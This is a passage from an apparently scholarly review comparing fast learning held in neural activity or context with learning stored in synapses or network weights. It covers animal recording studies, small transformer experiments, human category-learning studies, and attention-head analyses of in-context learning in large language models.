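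These recordings are good evidence that prefrontal activity comes to reflect a learned rule about how rewards behave, but they don't show what produced the change. Several days separated the early and late sessions, plenty of time for synapses to change, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not probe synapses directly. They still suggest that brain regions may modify their learning algorithms in this way "without necessitating ongoing synaptic modifications". That may be true, but a synaptic memory could have produced the same activity. Sun and colleagues also excluded a fifth rat, partly because the behavioural model fitted its choices poorly.

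In the third recording study, two options pay off 70% and 30% of the time, and they swap once near the middle of a block of 80 trials. Suppose a monkey is 90% sure that option A is better, or odds of 9 to 1. A choice of A goes unrewarded 30% of the time if A is the better option and 70% of the time if it is the worse one, so each failure should multiply the odds by 3/7, and each reward by 7/3. One failure lowers the monkey's confidence to 79%, a second to 62%, and a third to 41%, at which point B is the better bet. The ideal calculation also has to allow for a swap between trials, which would make the monkey switch sooner. On a logarithmic scale, every outcome adds or subtracts the same amount, so a circuit could do the calculation with one quantity that moves up after a failure and down after a reward.

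Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, found activity like this in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. They analysed eight sessions, each with 573 to 1,023 neurons, and identified a pattern of activity that tracked the probability that a swap had occurred. The pattern generally grew after failures and shrank after rewards, and the researchers could predict it well by adding up the average effects of past outcomes. It was steady at the start of each trial, then changed rapidly as the monkey made its choice. How it changed depended on its starting level, so information about past rewards survived this rapid change.

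The researchers compared the monkeys with 40 recurrent networks, which showed similar activity. A single unit's response to an input fades within about 20 milliseconds, while a trial lasts 500, so the networks had to keep track of past outcomes through the connections between their units. When the researchers pushed a network's activity along the pattern, it switched options earlier, and when they pushed in the opposite direction, it switched later. They did not do this in the monkeys, where they could show only that natural variations in the pattern correlated with variations in choice-related activity.

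The journal eLife judged the findings of *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, by Kim and colleagues, valuable but the evidence incomplete. In the published reviews, one reviewer doubted that the statistical method had found the direction along which the networks compute the probability of a swap. Another pointed out that the researchers had lined up the trials around the moment when the animal changed its choice, so the analysis may have produced some of the rise and fall in the pattern. Kim and colleagues replied that earlier work had shown that neural activity predicts this moment.

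The reviewers also questioned the networks, which contained only inhibitory units and were trained to imitate an ideal observer. The researchers had left out excitatory units partly to save computer memory, and they agreed that training networks on the task itself would be more natural. Because the networks learned by imitation, they are weak evidence about how an animal acquires the ability. They still show that a circuit with fixed weights can carry evidence across trials while making choices.

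None of the recording studies can show whether learning took place in activity or in connections, and brain imaging in people has the same limitation. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* found that people adapted both quickly and slowly, but could not determine which of the two was responsible for either kind of learning.

### Fast learning that does change synapses

Synapses can sometimes change quickly, although the prefrontal theory contrasts fast activity with slow synaptic change. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. In a running mouse, one long burst of electrical activity in a neuron's dendrites can make the neuron fire at a new location, and it keeps firing there on later laps. The burst changes the strength of inputs that were active within a few seconds of it. An animal with this ability could store the outcome of a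 single trial in its synapses rather than in ongoing activity.

The striatum has a mechanism better suited to learning from reward. In slices of mouse striatum, a recently active synapse grows if dopamine arrives within about two seconds, which is long enough to link an action with the reward that follows. This growth also depends on CaMKII, but Hattori and colleagues blocked the enzyme only in orbitofrontal neurons. The slice experiments show that synapses can change quickly, but not that a trained animal relies on these changes from one trial to the next.

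Very simple synapses could do the arithmetic needed to update the value of an option. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* describes synapses that are either weak or strong, where the share of strong synapses represents the value. Suppose 50 out of 100 synapses are strong, so the value is 0.5. If a reward turns a tenth of the weak synapses strong, 55 are strong and the value is 0.55. The standard formula for updating values gives the same answer with a learning rate of 0.1. Fitting that formula to an animal's choices therefore can't show whether the animal's synapses or its firing did the updating.

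Fruit flies provide a clear case of synaptic learning. Many animals divide their choices among options in proportion to the rewards they get from each, which psychologists call matching. According to Bompey's *From Vinyl to Visions*, James Fitzgerald and colleagues found that flies do this too, and that it depends on synaptic plasticity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning in the insect brain. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulated network also showed matching, but with frozen weights, so either synaptic change or ongoing activity can produce the behaviour. The fly result doesn't establish which mechanism mammals use, since a mammal's cortex has far more recurrent connections that can sustain activity.

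### Learning or recognising a familiar situation

On a rival account, expert animals in these tasks know the few situations that can occur and work out which one they are in, rather than learning values. Neuroscientists call the situation a hidden state because the animal can't observe it directly and has to infer it from what happens. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, compare this inference with the way people behave differently at weekends without relearning the value of going to work every Saturday.

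This account fits the design of Hattori and colleagues' task. The spouts had only four combinations of reward probabilities, and the better side alternated from one block to the next. After weeks of practice, a mouse needed only to notice that the sides had swapped.

Mice do seem to move towards this strategy with training. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, 18 mice moved between two sites, only one of which could give water at a time. When the active site stopped giving water, a mouse had to decide how many failures to tolerate before leaving. A mouse that keeps a running value for each site will be more patient at a site that has given many rewards. A mouse that infers the hidden state will be equally patient after one reward or many, because a single reward proves that the site is active. In the first three days, the mice tolerated more failures after more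 rewards. By days 10 to 12, the number of rewards mattered much less.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found further evidence in a version of the two-step task whose two final states were reward ports. As before, when one was likely to give a reward, the other was not. The mice's dopamine signals, unlike their choices, could distinguish inference from learning separate values for the two ports. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response was smaller if the mouse reached the other port on the next trial. One would expect this if the mice understood that a single hidden state governed both ports.

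The researchers then activated or inhibited dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome. Neither changed the mice's later choices, although real rewards changed them strongly. This counts against the idea that these expert mice adapted from trial to trial through dopamine-driven synaptic changes. In Stopper and colleagues' experiments, however, altering dopamine changed rats' preferences, so the role of dopamine probably depends on the task.

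To explain their data, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a model in which the cortex learns to track the hidden state by predicting the next observation, much as a language model learns by predicting the next token. In the model, dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, which learn what to do in each state. This contradicts Wang and Kurth-Nelson's second premise, that a dopamine signal trains the prefrontal network, but it is compatible with their broader claim that slow synaptic change builds a circuit whose activity adapts quickly.

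Inference and learning through activity can overlap. An animal that infers a hidden state still has to remember its evidence from one trial to the next, like the monkey whose odds fell from 9 to 1 after a run of failures. That memory could be held in firing or in synapses, so evidence of inference does not show where the memory is stored. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* points to a formal link between meta-reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference, in which training on many tasks gives a network a prior over the tasks it may face. On this view, an expert learner is making inferences about a familiar family of tasks.

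A task outside the familiar set could distinguish the two accounts. An animal that can only recognise known states should adapt poorly to a pair of reward probabilities it has never met, whereas one that has acquired a general way of learning should cope. Hattori and colleagues did not run this test, so their expert mice may resemble the Boolean learner of 2001, which was fast because it only had to identify one of 16 known functions. That would still be useful flexibility without synaptic change, but it would be limited to familiar tasks.

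### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet blocked lasting plasticity in all the likely places at once while a trained animal learned something new. The obvious next step is to repeat Hattori and colleagues' test on expert mice with the inhibitor in the striatum as well as the orbitofrontal cortex. Each session should also present a new problem from a familiar family, such as Harlow's pairs of unfamiliar objects, so that the mice can't succeed just by noticing that two known options have swapped. If the mice still learned, it would be much harder to attribute their learning to lasting synaptic change. A failure would be harder to interpret, because blocking plasticity in the striatum might affect movement or motivation too.

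An experimenter should also try to change the memory directly. Kim and colleagues shifted the activity that tracked past outcomes in their networks, which changed when the networks switched. In an animal, the experimenter could shift prefrontal activity between trials in the direction it normally moves after a reward, then measure how long the effect lasts. If the activity is the memory, the shift should act like a real reward and influence choices for several trials. If the memory is in synapses, the activity should soon return to its earlier level, unless the shift itself changed those synapses. Blocking plasticity at the same time would reduce that risk.

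Researchers have already tried a brief push of this kind in the habenula. In *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, they used light to stimulate one type of neuron there in two mice, recorded the responses of more than a thousand cells, and concluded that the region accumulates reward history as a persistent level of activity. Nobody has combined such a push with a block on plasticity in the prefrontal cortex.

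Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Brain mechanism of foraging*, built one network that stores the values of actions in its synapses and another that stores them in sustained activity. Both reproduced the existing data, but only the second needs separate groups of neurons to deliver the reward signal for each action, with connections that push the activity in exactly the direction that represents that action's value. Experimenters could look for such neurons and silence them at the moment of reward. If these neurons exist, and if expert animals still learn new problems while CaMKII is blocked in both the cortex and the striatum, short-term synaptic change would be the main remaining alternative to a memory held in firing.

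## Small networks that learn both in context and in weights, compared with people

In an artificial network, unlike an animal's brain, lasting plasticity is a setting in the program. Researchers can let the weights of a small network change, freeze them, or cut off the network's access to the examples in its input, and compare the results. They can also control all of the network's training input, which is impossible with an adult animal's experience or a model trained on much of the web. Experiments on small networks can therefore show what leads a learner to rely on its context or its weights, and the disadvantages of each. Several of the tasks come from psychology, so researchers can also compare the networks with people.

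### Training data that favour context

Large language models can learn from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so, so the ability must come from ordinary text, the transformer's design or both. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning arose when the training data were bursty, with items appearing in clusters, and contained many classes that each appeared rarely. Ordinary text has both properties. A minor character's name may occur fifty times in one novel and in no other book, so looking back at earlier pages helps a network much more than storing the name in its weights. In-context learning was also stronger when an item's meaning could change between occasions. In the first experiments, no network learned well both in context and in its weights. According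 to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), in-context learning takes much longer to appear without such properties in the training data, or never does.

These data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, which is awkward for a theory of the prefrontal cortex that relies on recurrent networks. However, the recurrent networks of Hochreiter and colleagues and of Wang and Kurth-Nelson learned through their activity after training on tasks that kept changing. Recurrent networks may need training that more strongly favors in-context learning because they have to store the context in a fixed number of activations.

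In-context learning can also fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that transformers could learn in context early in training and later come to rely on their weights. This can happen only if the weights can hold the answers. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each of about 410 million training prompts had its own way of assigning labels. These were far too many to memorise, so the network had to use the context.

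In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model to explain both the rise and the fall of in-context learning. In the model, a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses the weights. They worked out which properties of the data favour each predictor, and a full transformer behaved similarly on the same data. Fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts could also produce similar behaviour.

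### Stable labels and reliable prompts

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*) compares learning in context and in weights with two ways organisms adapt. The water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet if it detects chemicals from predators, and otherwise saves the energy. Such a flexible response is useful when conditions vary and the cue is reliable. If conditions stay the same for many generations, selection tends to build the trait into the genes. A network's weights correspond to the genes and its prompt to the cue.

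To test the idea, Ku and colleagues gave each of 1,623 handwritten characters a hidden label, 0 or 1. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels and asked for the label of a third image, which showed one of the same two characters. A four-layer transformer could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training. The researchers varied the probability that a character would keep its label from one training step to the next and the probability that the label in the prompt was correct.

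They then tested the networks on prompts whose labels were independent of the current training labels, so that the answers would show whether a network was using the prompt or its weights. They measured the network's error against the answer from training and against the answer in the prompt, and divided the first error by the sum of the two. A score of 1 means the network relied entirely on the prompt, and 0 means it relied entirely on its weights.

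When the labels never changed, the networks mostly relied on their weights, and when labels changed often, they relied on the prompt if it was reliable. Prompt reliability was the main factor whenever the correlation between a character's successive labels was below 0.95. At a correlation of 0.95, each label had a 2.5% chance of flipping at every step. There were 128 prompts per step, so if the questions were spread evenly, a given character came up about once every 13 steps. By then its label would have changed about a quarter of the time, so a correct label in the prompt was much better than a remembered one.

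When the prompt was always right, the networks kept using it even if the labels never changed. Evolutionary theory would predict a switch to memorised labels, because staying flexible continually uses an organism's resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the context may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard.

In their other task, the network saw ten points on a sine wave and had to predict another, while the wave's height and phase varied during training. Networks again relied more on their weights when the wave was more stable and more on the prompt when the points were more accurate, but they acquired the two strategies in a different order. When the character labels never changed, the networks used the prompt at first and gradually moved to their weights, as Aaditya Singh and colleagues had found. When the sine waves were moderately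 stable, the networks first stored an approximate wave in their weights and learned to use the prompt later.

Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. Copying a label is easier than memorising 1,623 of them, but storing one wave is easier than learning a method for fitting new waves. To test this, they cut the number of characters to 100, which made memorising easier. The networks then used their weights first, with scores below 0.2, before switching to the prompt. In-context learning therefore does not always come first and then fade.

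Riopelle's monkeys fit the same pattern, since practice helped them with new problems only when the correct object kept changing.

### People and transformers on the same task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) tested how training data affected learning in 530 people and in small transformers. On each trial, a person saw an image in the middle of a ring of seven images and seven numbers. The ring included a copy of the central image, and the correct answer was the number three places clockwise from that copy. Participants weren't told this rule, but they got feedback after every trial, so they could either work it out or memorise which number went with each image.

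In the first experiment, each participant had 150 training trials. One group saw a new central image on every trial, while in the most repetitive group a single image appeared on 139 of them. The researchers then tested whether people could apply the rule to new images and remember the old ones when the ring gave no help. The group with varied images scored 86% on the rule and 7% on memory, where guessing would give 10%. The most repetitive group scored 17% on the rule and 97% on memory. Transformers showed the same reversal at about the same degree of repetition, and a preregistered repeat with 120 new participants confirmed the human results.

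Only about 4% of people and 7% of transformers learned both strategies to any degree, and those transformers did poorly. But when half the trials used varied images and half repetitive ones, 34% of people and about 62% of transformers did well on both tests. The trade-off between the two kinds of learning therefore depends on the training data, not on a fixed limit on what one network can hold.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images first were better at the rule than people who saw them last, and remembered the repeated images just as well. Transformers ended up with whichever strategy the later training favoured, because the weight changes that produced it overwrote the earlier one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

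The experiment shows when learners use the information in front of them instead of their memory of earlier trials. It doesn't show that people stored what they had learned as neural activity. The ring stayed on the screen, so they did not need to remember its contents, and they learned the rule itself over many trials, as the transformers did through weight change.

A smaller experiment with 40 participants gives some evidence about how people did the task. The researchers blurred the display, and participants had to move a clear window over it with the mouse. People who had trained on varied images went to the matching image and then to the number three places after it. The transformers used a similar lookup, much like the one that links "trastin" to "green", but they connected all the images with their numbers at once.

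### Blocked and interleaved examples

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) used the order of examples to study the two kinds of learning in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*. People tend to learn categories with a simple rule better when the examples come in blocks, one category at a time, and categories without such a rule better when the examples are interleaved, or randomly mixed. In the study that Russin and colleagues imitated, the advantage of blocking was 0.47 standard deviations and the advantage of interleaving was 0.33. Some psychologists attribute this pattern to two separate learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that learns gradually by trial and error. Russin and colleagues asked whether a single network could produce both effects.

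Their first task had 64 items that differed in two features with eight values each, such as the length and angle of a line. In the rule-like version, one feature decided the category, so short lines might be A and long lines B. In the rotated version, the boundary between the categories ran diagonally, so both features mattered. The network studied 32 items, 16 from each category, and the other 32 were available to test generalisation.

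The second task came from an experiment in which people learned the positions of coloured animals on a five-by-five grid. Colour determined one coordinate and animal determined the other. People studied only nine of the 25 combinations: all five animals in one colour, and one animal in all five colours. Suppose the blue alligator is at (3, 2), the green alligator at (5, 2) and the blue elephant at (3, 4). Someone who has never seen the green elephant can work out that it belongs at (5, 4), because green means 5 and elephant means 4. This is compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In that experiment, 47 of 58 people generalised this way after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved ones. Russin and colleagues added a rotated version, in which changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates.

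Russin and colleagues ran both tasks in three ways. A network that started with random weights could learn only by weight change. To make a network that could learn in context, they trained it on 12,000 other tasks of the same kind, all rule-like and blocked, and then froze its weights. They also let the weights of networks trained this way keep changing, so that they could learn in both ways at once. The table shows the accuracies reported in the 2024 version of the study for each kind of learning on its own.

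| Task | Order of examples | Weight change alone, studied items | Context alone, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, rule-like | Blocked | 50.0% | 99.1% |
| Categories, rule-like | Interleaved | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Categories, rotated | Blocked | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Categories, rotated | Interleaved | 97.9% | 62.8% |
| Animals, rule-like | Blocked | 44.6% | 100.0% |
| Animals, rule-like | Interleaved | 100.0% | 23.3% |
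| Animals, rotated | Blocked | 50.7% | 0.4% |
| Animals, rotated | Interleaved | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The last two columns use different test items, so they can show how order affects each kind of learning but not which kind is better. With weight change alone, interleaving was always better. In the category task, the network scored exactly 50% after blocked training because it learned the second category and forgot the first. In the animal task, weight change alone failed on the 16 unstudied combinations, whatever the order. With context alone, blocking was better on the rule-like tasks. The trained network placed every unseen animal correctly after blocked examples but misplaced most of them after interleaved ones.

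When the networks could learn both in context and in weights, they learned the rotated tasks better with interleaved training than with blocked training. The context didn't provide the answers, so the weights changed a lot, and blocked training caused forgetting. For categories, accuracy on the studied items was 61.8% after blocked training and 100% after interleaved training. For animals, it was 63.0% and 100%. On the rule-like tasks with blocked examples, the networks were nearly perfect from the start and their weights hardly changed. One network could therefore show the same opposite effects of training order as people, without two separate systems.

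The network matches people only in the direction of the effects. On the rule-like animal task, the network's score fell from 100% to 23.3% without blocking, while the share of people who generalised fell from 81% to 60%. The network's blocking figures also come from new items before any weight change, while its interleaving figures come from studied items after the weights had changed. No participants in the original study did the rotated animal task, so the advantage of interleaving there is still a prediction about people.

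Russin and colleagues also selected their networks, excluding any that scored below 90% in context after the preliminary training. Their totals suggest that only three of ten passed on the animal task, although all ten apparently did on the category task. As in the simulations of Harlow's experiment, the same training can produce a good learner from one random starting point and a poor one from another.

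Russin and colleagues also gave the animal task to two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which had to learn it from the prompt alone. On the rule-like version, Llama 2 scored 93.9% with blocked examples and 83.0% with interleaved ones, and GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%. The difference for GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant on its own, as the researchers collected only 80 answers per condition. On the rotated version, Llama 2 scored about 24% and GPT-3.5 about 1% or less. Training on ordinary text had therefore given both models some ability to combine rules from a prompt, and had given at least one of them a preference for blocked examples. Both models are now old, and larger ones may do better on the rotated version.

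### Less error, less memory

When a network can work out an answer from its context, training does little to store that answer in its weights, because weight changes depend on error. If the network gives the correct token a probability p, the error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score, is p − 1. A network that has worked out the answer from its context might give it a probability of 0.99, for an error signal of −0.01. A network that gives it a probability of 0.5 has an error signal of −0.5, which is fifty times as large.

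Russin and colleagues tested this by hiding each example in the prompt from the network's attention with some probability. As that probability rose, the networks generalised less well from context, learned more slowly and made more errors. But when the researchers later removed the examples altogether, the networks that had made more errors remembered the answers better.

People show a similar trade-off, according to the studies that Russin and colleagues review. When people have only a few associations to learn, they can hold them in working memory and become almost perfect after a few presentations. When they have more to learn at once, they need many more presentations but remember the associations better later. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also show stronger signs of reward prediction errors when there is more to learn. This would make sense if, with few associations,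 the brain's activity supplied the right answer early on, leaving little error to drive synaptic change.

The comparison is limited because hiding examples at random only crudely imitates a full working memory, and the network's memory test involved no delay, only a prompt without examples. Brains also seem able to store information without making many errors, as when the young monkeys in Medin's review remembered old problems after a month. The hippocampus, which records single episodes, may let brains avoid the trade-off these small networks face.

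Even so, the trade-off matters for the claim that activity can substitute for synaptic change. Activity can do so in these networks while the context is available, but the better they learn this way, the less their weights change and the less they retain once the context is gone.

### Whether the training tasks built in the ability

Critics have long argued that neural networks can't combine familiar parts in new ways as people do. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a well-known version of this argument in 1988, and networks that learn only by weight change still often fail tests of this ability, as they did on the animal task. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a transformer could generalise much as people do after meta-learning on many tasks that required this kind of combination. Russin and colleagues built on their work.

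One objection is that the researchers built the ability in by choosing the training tasks. Russin and colleagues' results did depend heavily on that choice. Their networks preferred blocked examples because their preliminary training had used only blocked examples. When the researchers trained networks on rotated animal tasks instead, the results reversed, and the networks did well on new rotated tasks and poorly on the ordinary ones. In their 2024 version, Russin and colleagues write that a modeller can use meta-learning to "impart any inductive bias" (any built-in preference for certain solutions) as long as a set of examples can express it.

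The rotated animal task also has a short rule. The green elephant's position equals the green alligator's plus the blue elephant's minus the blue alligator's. With the earlier numbers, (5, 2) + (3, 4) − (3, 2) = (5, 4), and rotating the grid doesn't change the relationship. A network with a general ability to find rules could have found this one, but the networks trained on ordinary grids placed only three of 960 unseen animals correctly on rotated grids.

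Transformers trained to fit curves have a similar weakness. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* traces their failures on unfamiliar problems to a limit on how large their outputs could be and to attention that concentrated on a few of the examples.

The main reply is that people also come to these experiments prepared. Adults already know that colour and type of animal are separate features, so a network that has seen thousands of related tasks may be a fairer comparison than one with random weights. Russin and colleagues leave open whether this preparation corresponds to evolution or to learning in childhood. They point to evidence that children have particular trouble with rule-based categories but can match adults on categories based on overall resemblance. We would expect this if people, like the networks, can learn by gradual adjustment from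 the start but develop in-context learning through experience. The two language models also support the reply, because nobody had trained them specifically on the animal task.

The reply is convincing against the claim that no neural network can generalise compositionally, since the trained networks did so with their weights frozen. It explains less about human flexibility, because the researchers trained the networks on thousands of closely matched tasks, while people have to learn from a much messier world. Whether activity can substitute for synaptic change depends more on how far the circuit can generalise beyond its training than on where the ability came from, since weight changes have to build the circuit in any case. In the animal task, it did not generalise to a grid rotated by 45 degrees.

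## What large pretrained models do with examples in the prompt

The networks that learned the animal task had been trained on thousands of closely matched grids. Large language models get no such preparation for their users' tasks, yet a few solved examples in a prompt often improve their answers. The model may be learning a new task from the examples, or it may only be using them to recognise a task it learned in training. If it is only recognising the task, its activations carry little more than the choice of task, and the ability comes from earlier weight changes.

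A model needs very few examples to recognize a task it can already perform. Suppose that its weights can perform 1,000 tasks, and that each wrong task fits any given example half the time. One example leaves about 500 wrong tasks, two leave about 250, and ten leave about one. By contrast, a model that has to learn labels assigned by coin toss to 1,000 words must see all 1,000 labels. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves that if a model's training text is a mixture of tasks, the model can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt, mainly by identifying which one it faces. This would explain why short prompts work so well, but the theorem covers only tasks that were in the mixture.

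### Copying what came next

Researchers have traced part of this ability to individual attention heads, the separate comparisons that each layer of a transformer runs in parallel. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The lookup that linked "trastin" to "green" works this way.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified induction heads by giving a model 50 random tokens and then repeating the sequence. When the model reaches a token for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. The sequence is random, so the model cannot be recalling it from training.

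Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. Much of their evidence came from models with one to three layers, and they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Copying helps on that measure because names and phrases recur in a long text. It is less clear how copying helps with a few-shot prompt. If the examples are film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative", the final colon matches every earlier colon, and an induction head attends to all the labels. This can make "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words, but it does not indicate which is right.

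### A task as a vector

The output of some attention heads seems to represent the task itself. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found at about the same time that a single vector taken from a few-shot prompt can make a model perform the same task on a prompt with no examples. Researchers call this a function vector or a task vector.

To build a function vector for antonyms, an experimenter runs the model on many prompts that each contain ten pairs, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", and records the average output of every head at the last token. The experimenter then shuffles the answers, so that the pairs no longer show a consistent task, and runs the model again with one head's output replaced by its recorded average. If the correct antonym becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task. The heads with the largest effects across many tasks are called function vector heads,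 and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector. In an example from *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), adding this vector while a model reads a prompt without antonym pairs can make it answer with an antonym. The paper also divides the heads into "writers", which promote the task, and "cancellers", which work against it.

The same vector works for every word, so it cannot contain the antonyms. They must come from the weights, and the vector only determines how the model uses them.

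*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this division of labour in Google's small Gemma 2-2B model, using two abstract rules. One rule is to repeat the first of two items, and the other is to repeat the second. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time on the first rule and 11% on the second. Adding the matching function vector, scaled up 25 times, raised accuracy to 86% and 89%, while random vectors of the same size reduced it to 0.5%. When the experimenters also disabled nine heads that retrieve the chosen item, accuracy fell back to 13% and 29%. The vector specified the rule, but the model needed other heads, already present in its weights, to apply it.

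In these experiments the vector was an average over many prompts, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracted one from each prompt to study how the contributions of single examples combine. The current context produces such a vector, as it does the activity that Wang and Kurth-Nelson found in their simulated prefrontal network.

Function vectors seem to matter most when the model has already stored the answers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They compared tasks that need stored facts, such as naming a country's capital, with tasks that depend on a given text, such as detecting hate speech. For stored facts, the same few heads were important across tasks. For text-based tasks, the important heads varied more, and adding their outputs to prompts without examples had uneven effects and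 made one model worse. Kahardipraja et al. (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, also distinguish between heads that retrieve information from the context and heads that store facts about the world.

### Removing the heads

Yin and Steinhardt asked which kind of head few-shot performance depends on. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model they disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks, so that the output no longer depended on the prompt. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and compared it with accuracy after disabling heads at random.

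Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, which suggested that they mattered too. But a typical function vector head also ranked in about the top 10% of heads for induction, so the two experiments partly disabled the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

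Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. On that measure, the result was reversed in models with more than 345 million weights, where induction heads mattered more. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three newer models. It also reports that models that gain layers during training or reuse them in a loop relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

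The type of task matters too. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance, and on language tasks the models lost most of the benefit of the examples. Pattern tasks may depend more on copying. The overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found could explain some of the loss on language tasks.

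In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) followed earlier work by Pan and colleagues in dividing in-context learning into recognising the set of possible labels and learning which texts go with which label. In a sentiment task, recognition means identifying "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers, and learning means choosing between them. They looked for attention heads that do each job by measuring whether a head's output favours the labels as a group or the correct label over the others.

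Researchers disabled the top 3% of recognition heads and, separately, the top 3% of learning heads in Llama3-8B, then tested the model on seven datasets with eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of valid answers fell by only about 10%. Removing the learning heads made hardly any difference when the letters of the example texts were scrambled, which left no mapping to learn. The learning heads still mattered when the labels were replaced with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, which suggests that part of the model's ability to learn from examples does not depend on what the labels mean.

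The top induction heads overlapped heavily with the recognition heads, as one would expect if induction heads mainly make the available labels more likely outputs. Adding a vector built from the recognition heads raised the model's accuracy when it had no examples to about its few-shot level. This suggests that on these familiar classification tasks, the examples mainly supplied the list of permitted answers. A vector built from the learning heads worked better on a task with no fixed list of answers, writing film reviews with a given sentiment.

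### Random and swapped labels

Changing the labels in a prompt is a simpler way to separate recognition from learning, because the two predict different answers.

| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognises a stored task | If the model learns the mapping from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answers | Correct answers |
| Random | Correct answers | Near chance |
| Consistently swapped | Correct answers | Swapped answers |

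Early results conflicted on whether models learn from the labels in a prompt. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models used the examples mainly to identify the task and its format. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that models of about GPT-3's size could follow swapped labels, while smaller ones could not. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, concluded that models do use the relationship between texts and labels in a prompt, but that associations from training still influence their answers.

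Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with between 1 and 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy over eight datasets without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples, and 52.8% with eight examples whose labels were swapped. On a set of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.4% without examples to 47.4% with eight swapped ones, and the other 52.6% of its answers followed the swapped labels.

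Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override what labels mean, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible. The other figures suggest that the examples partly overrode the labels' usual meanings. Without examples, just under 10% of the model's answers would have agreed with the swapped labels, so eight examples raised agreement by more than 40 percentage points. One example had a much smaller effect, and the study did not test more than eight. The prompt also told the model to classify the review's sentiment, which conflicted with the swapped examples.

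Wang and colleagues used prompts with up to 32 examples and found that models with about a billion weights learned consistently swapped labels on text-based tasks, and generally improved with more examples. They measured improvement over the same model without examples, which scores low on swapped labels because it gives the true ones, so their result is compatible with Krishna Kumar's. Unlike Min and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on how many of the examples had correct labels.

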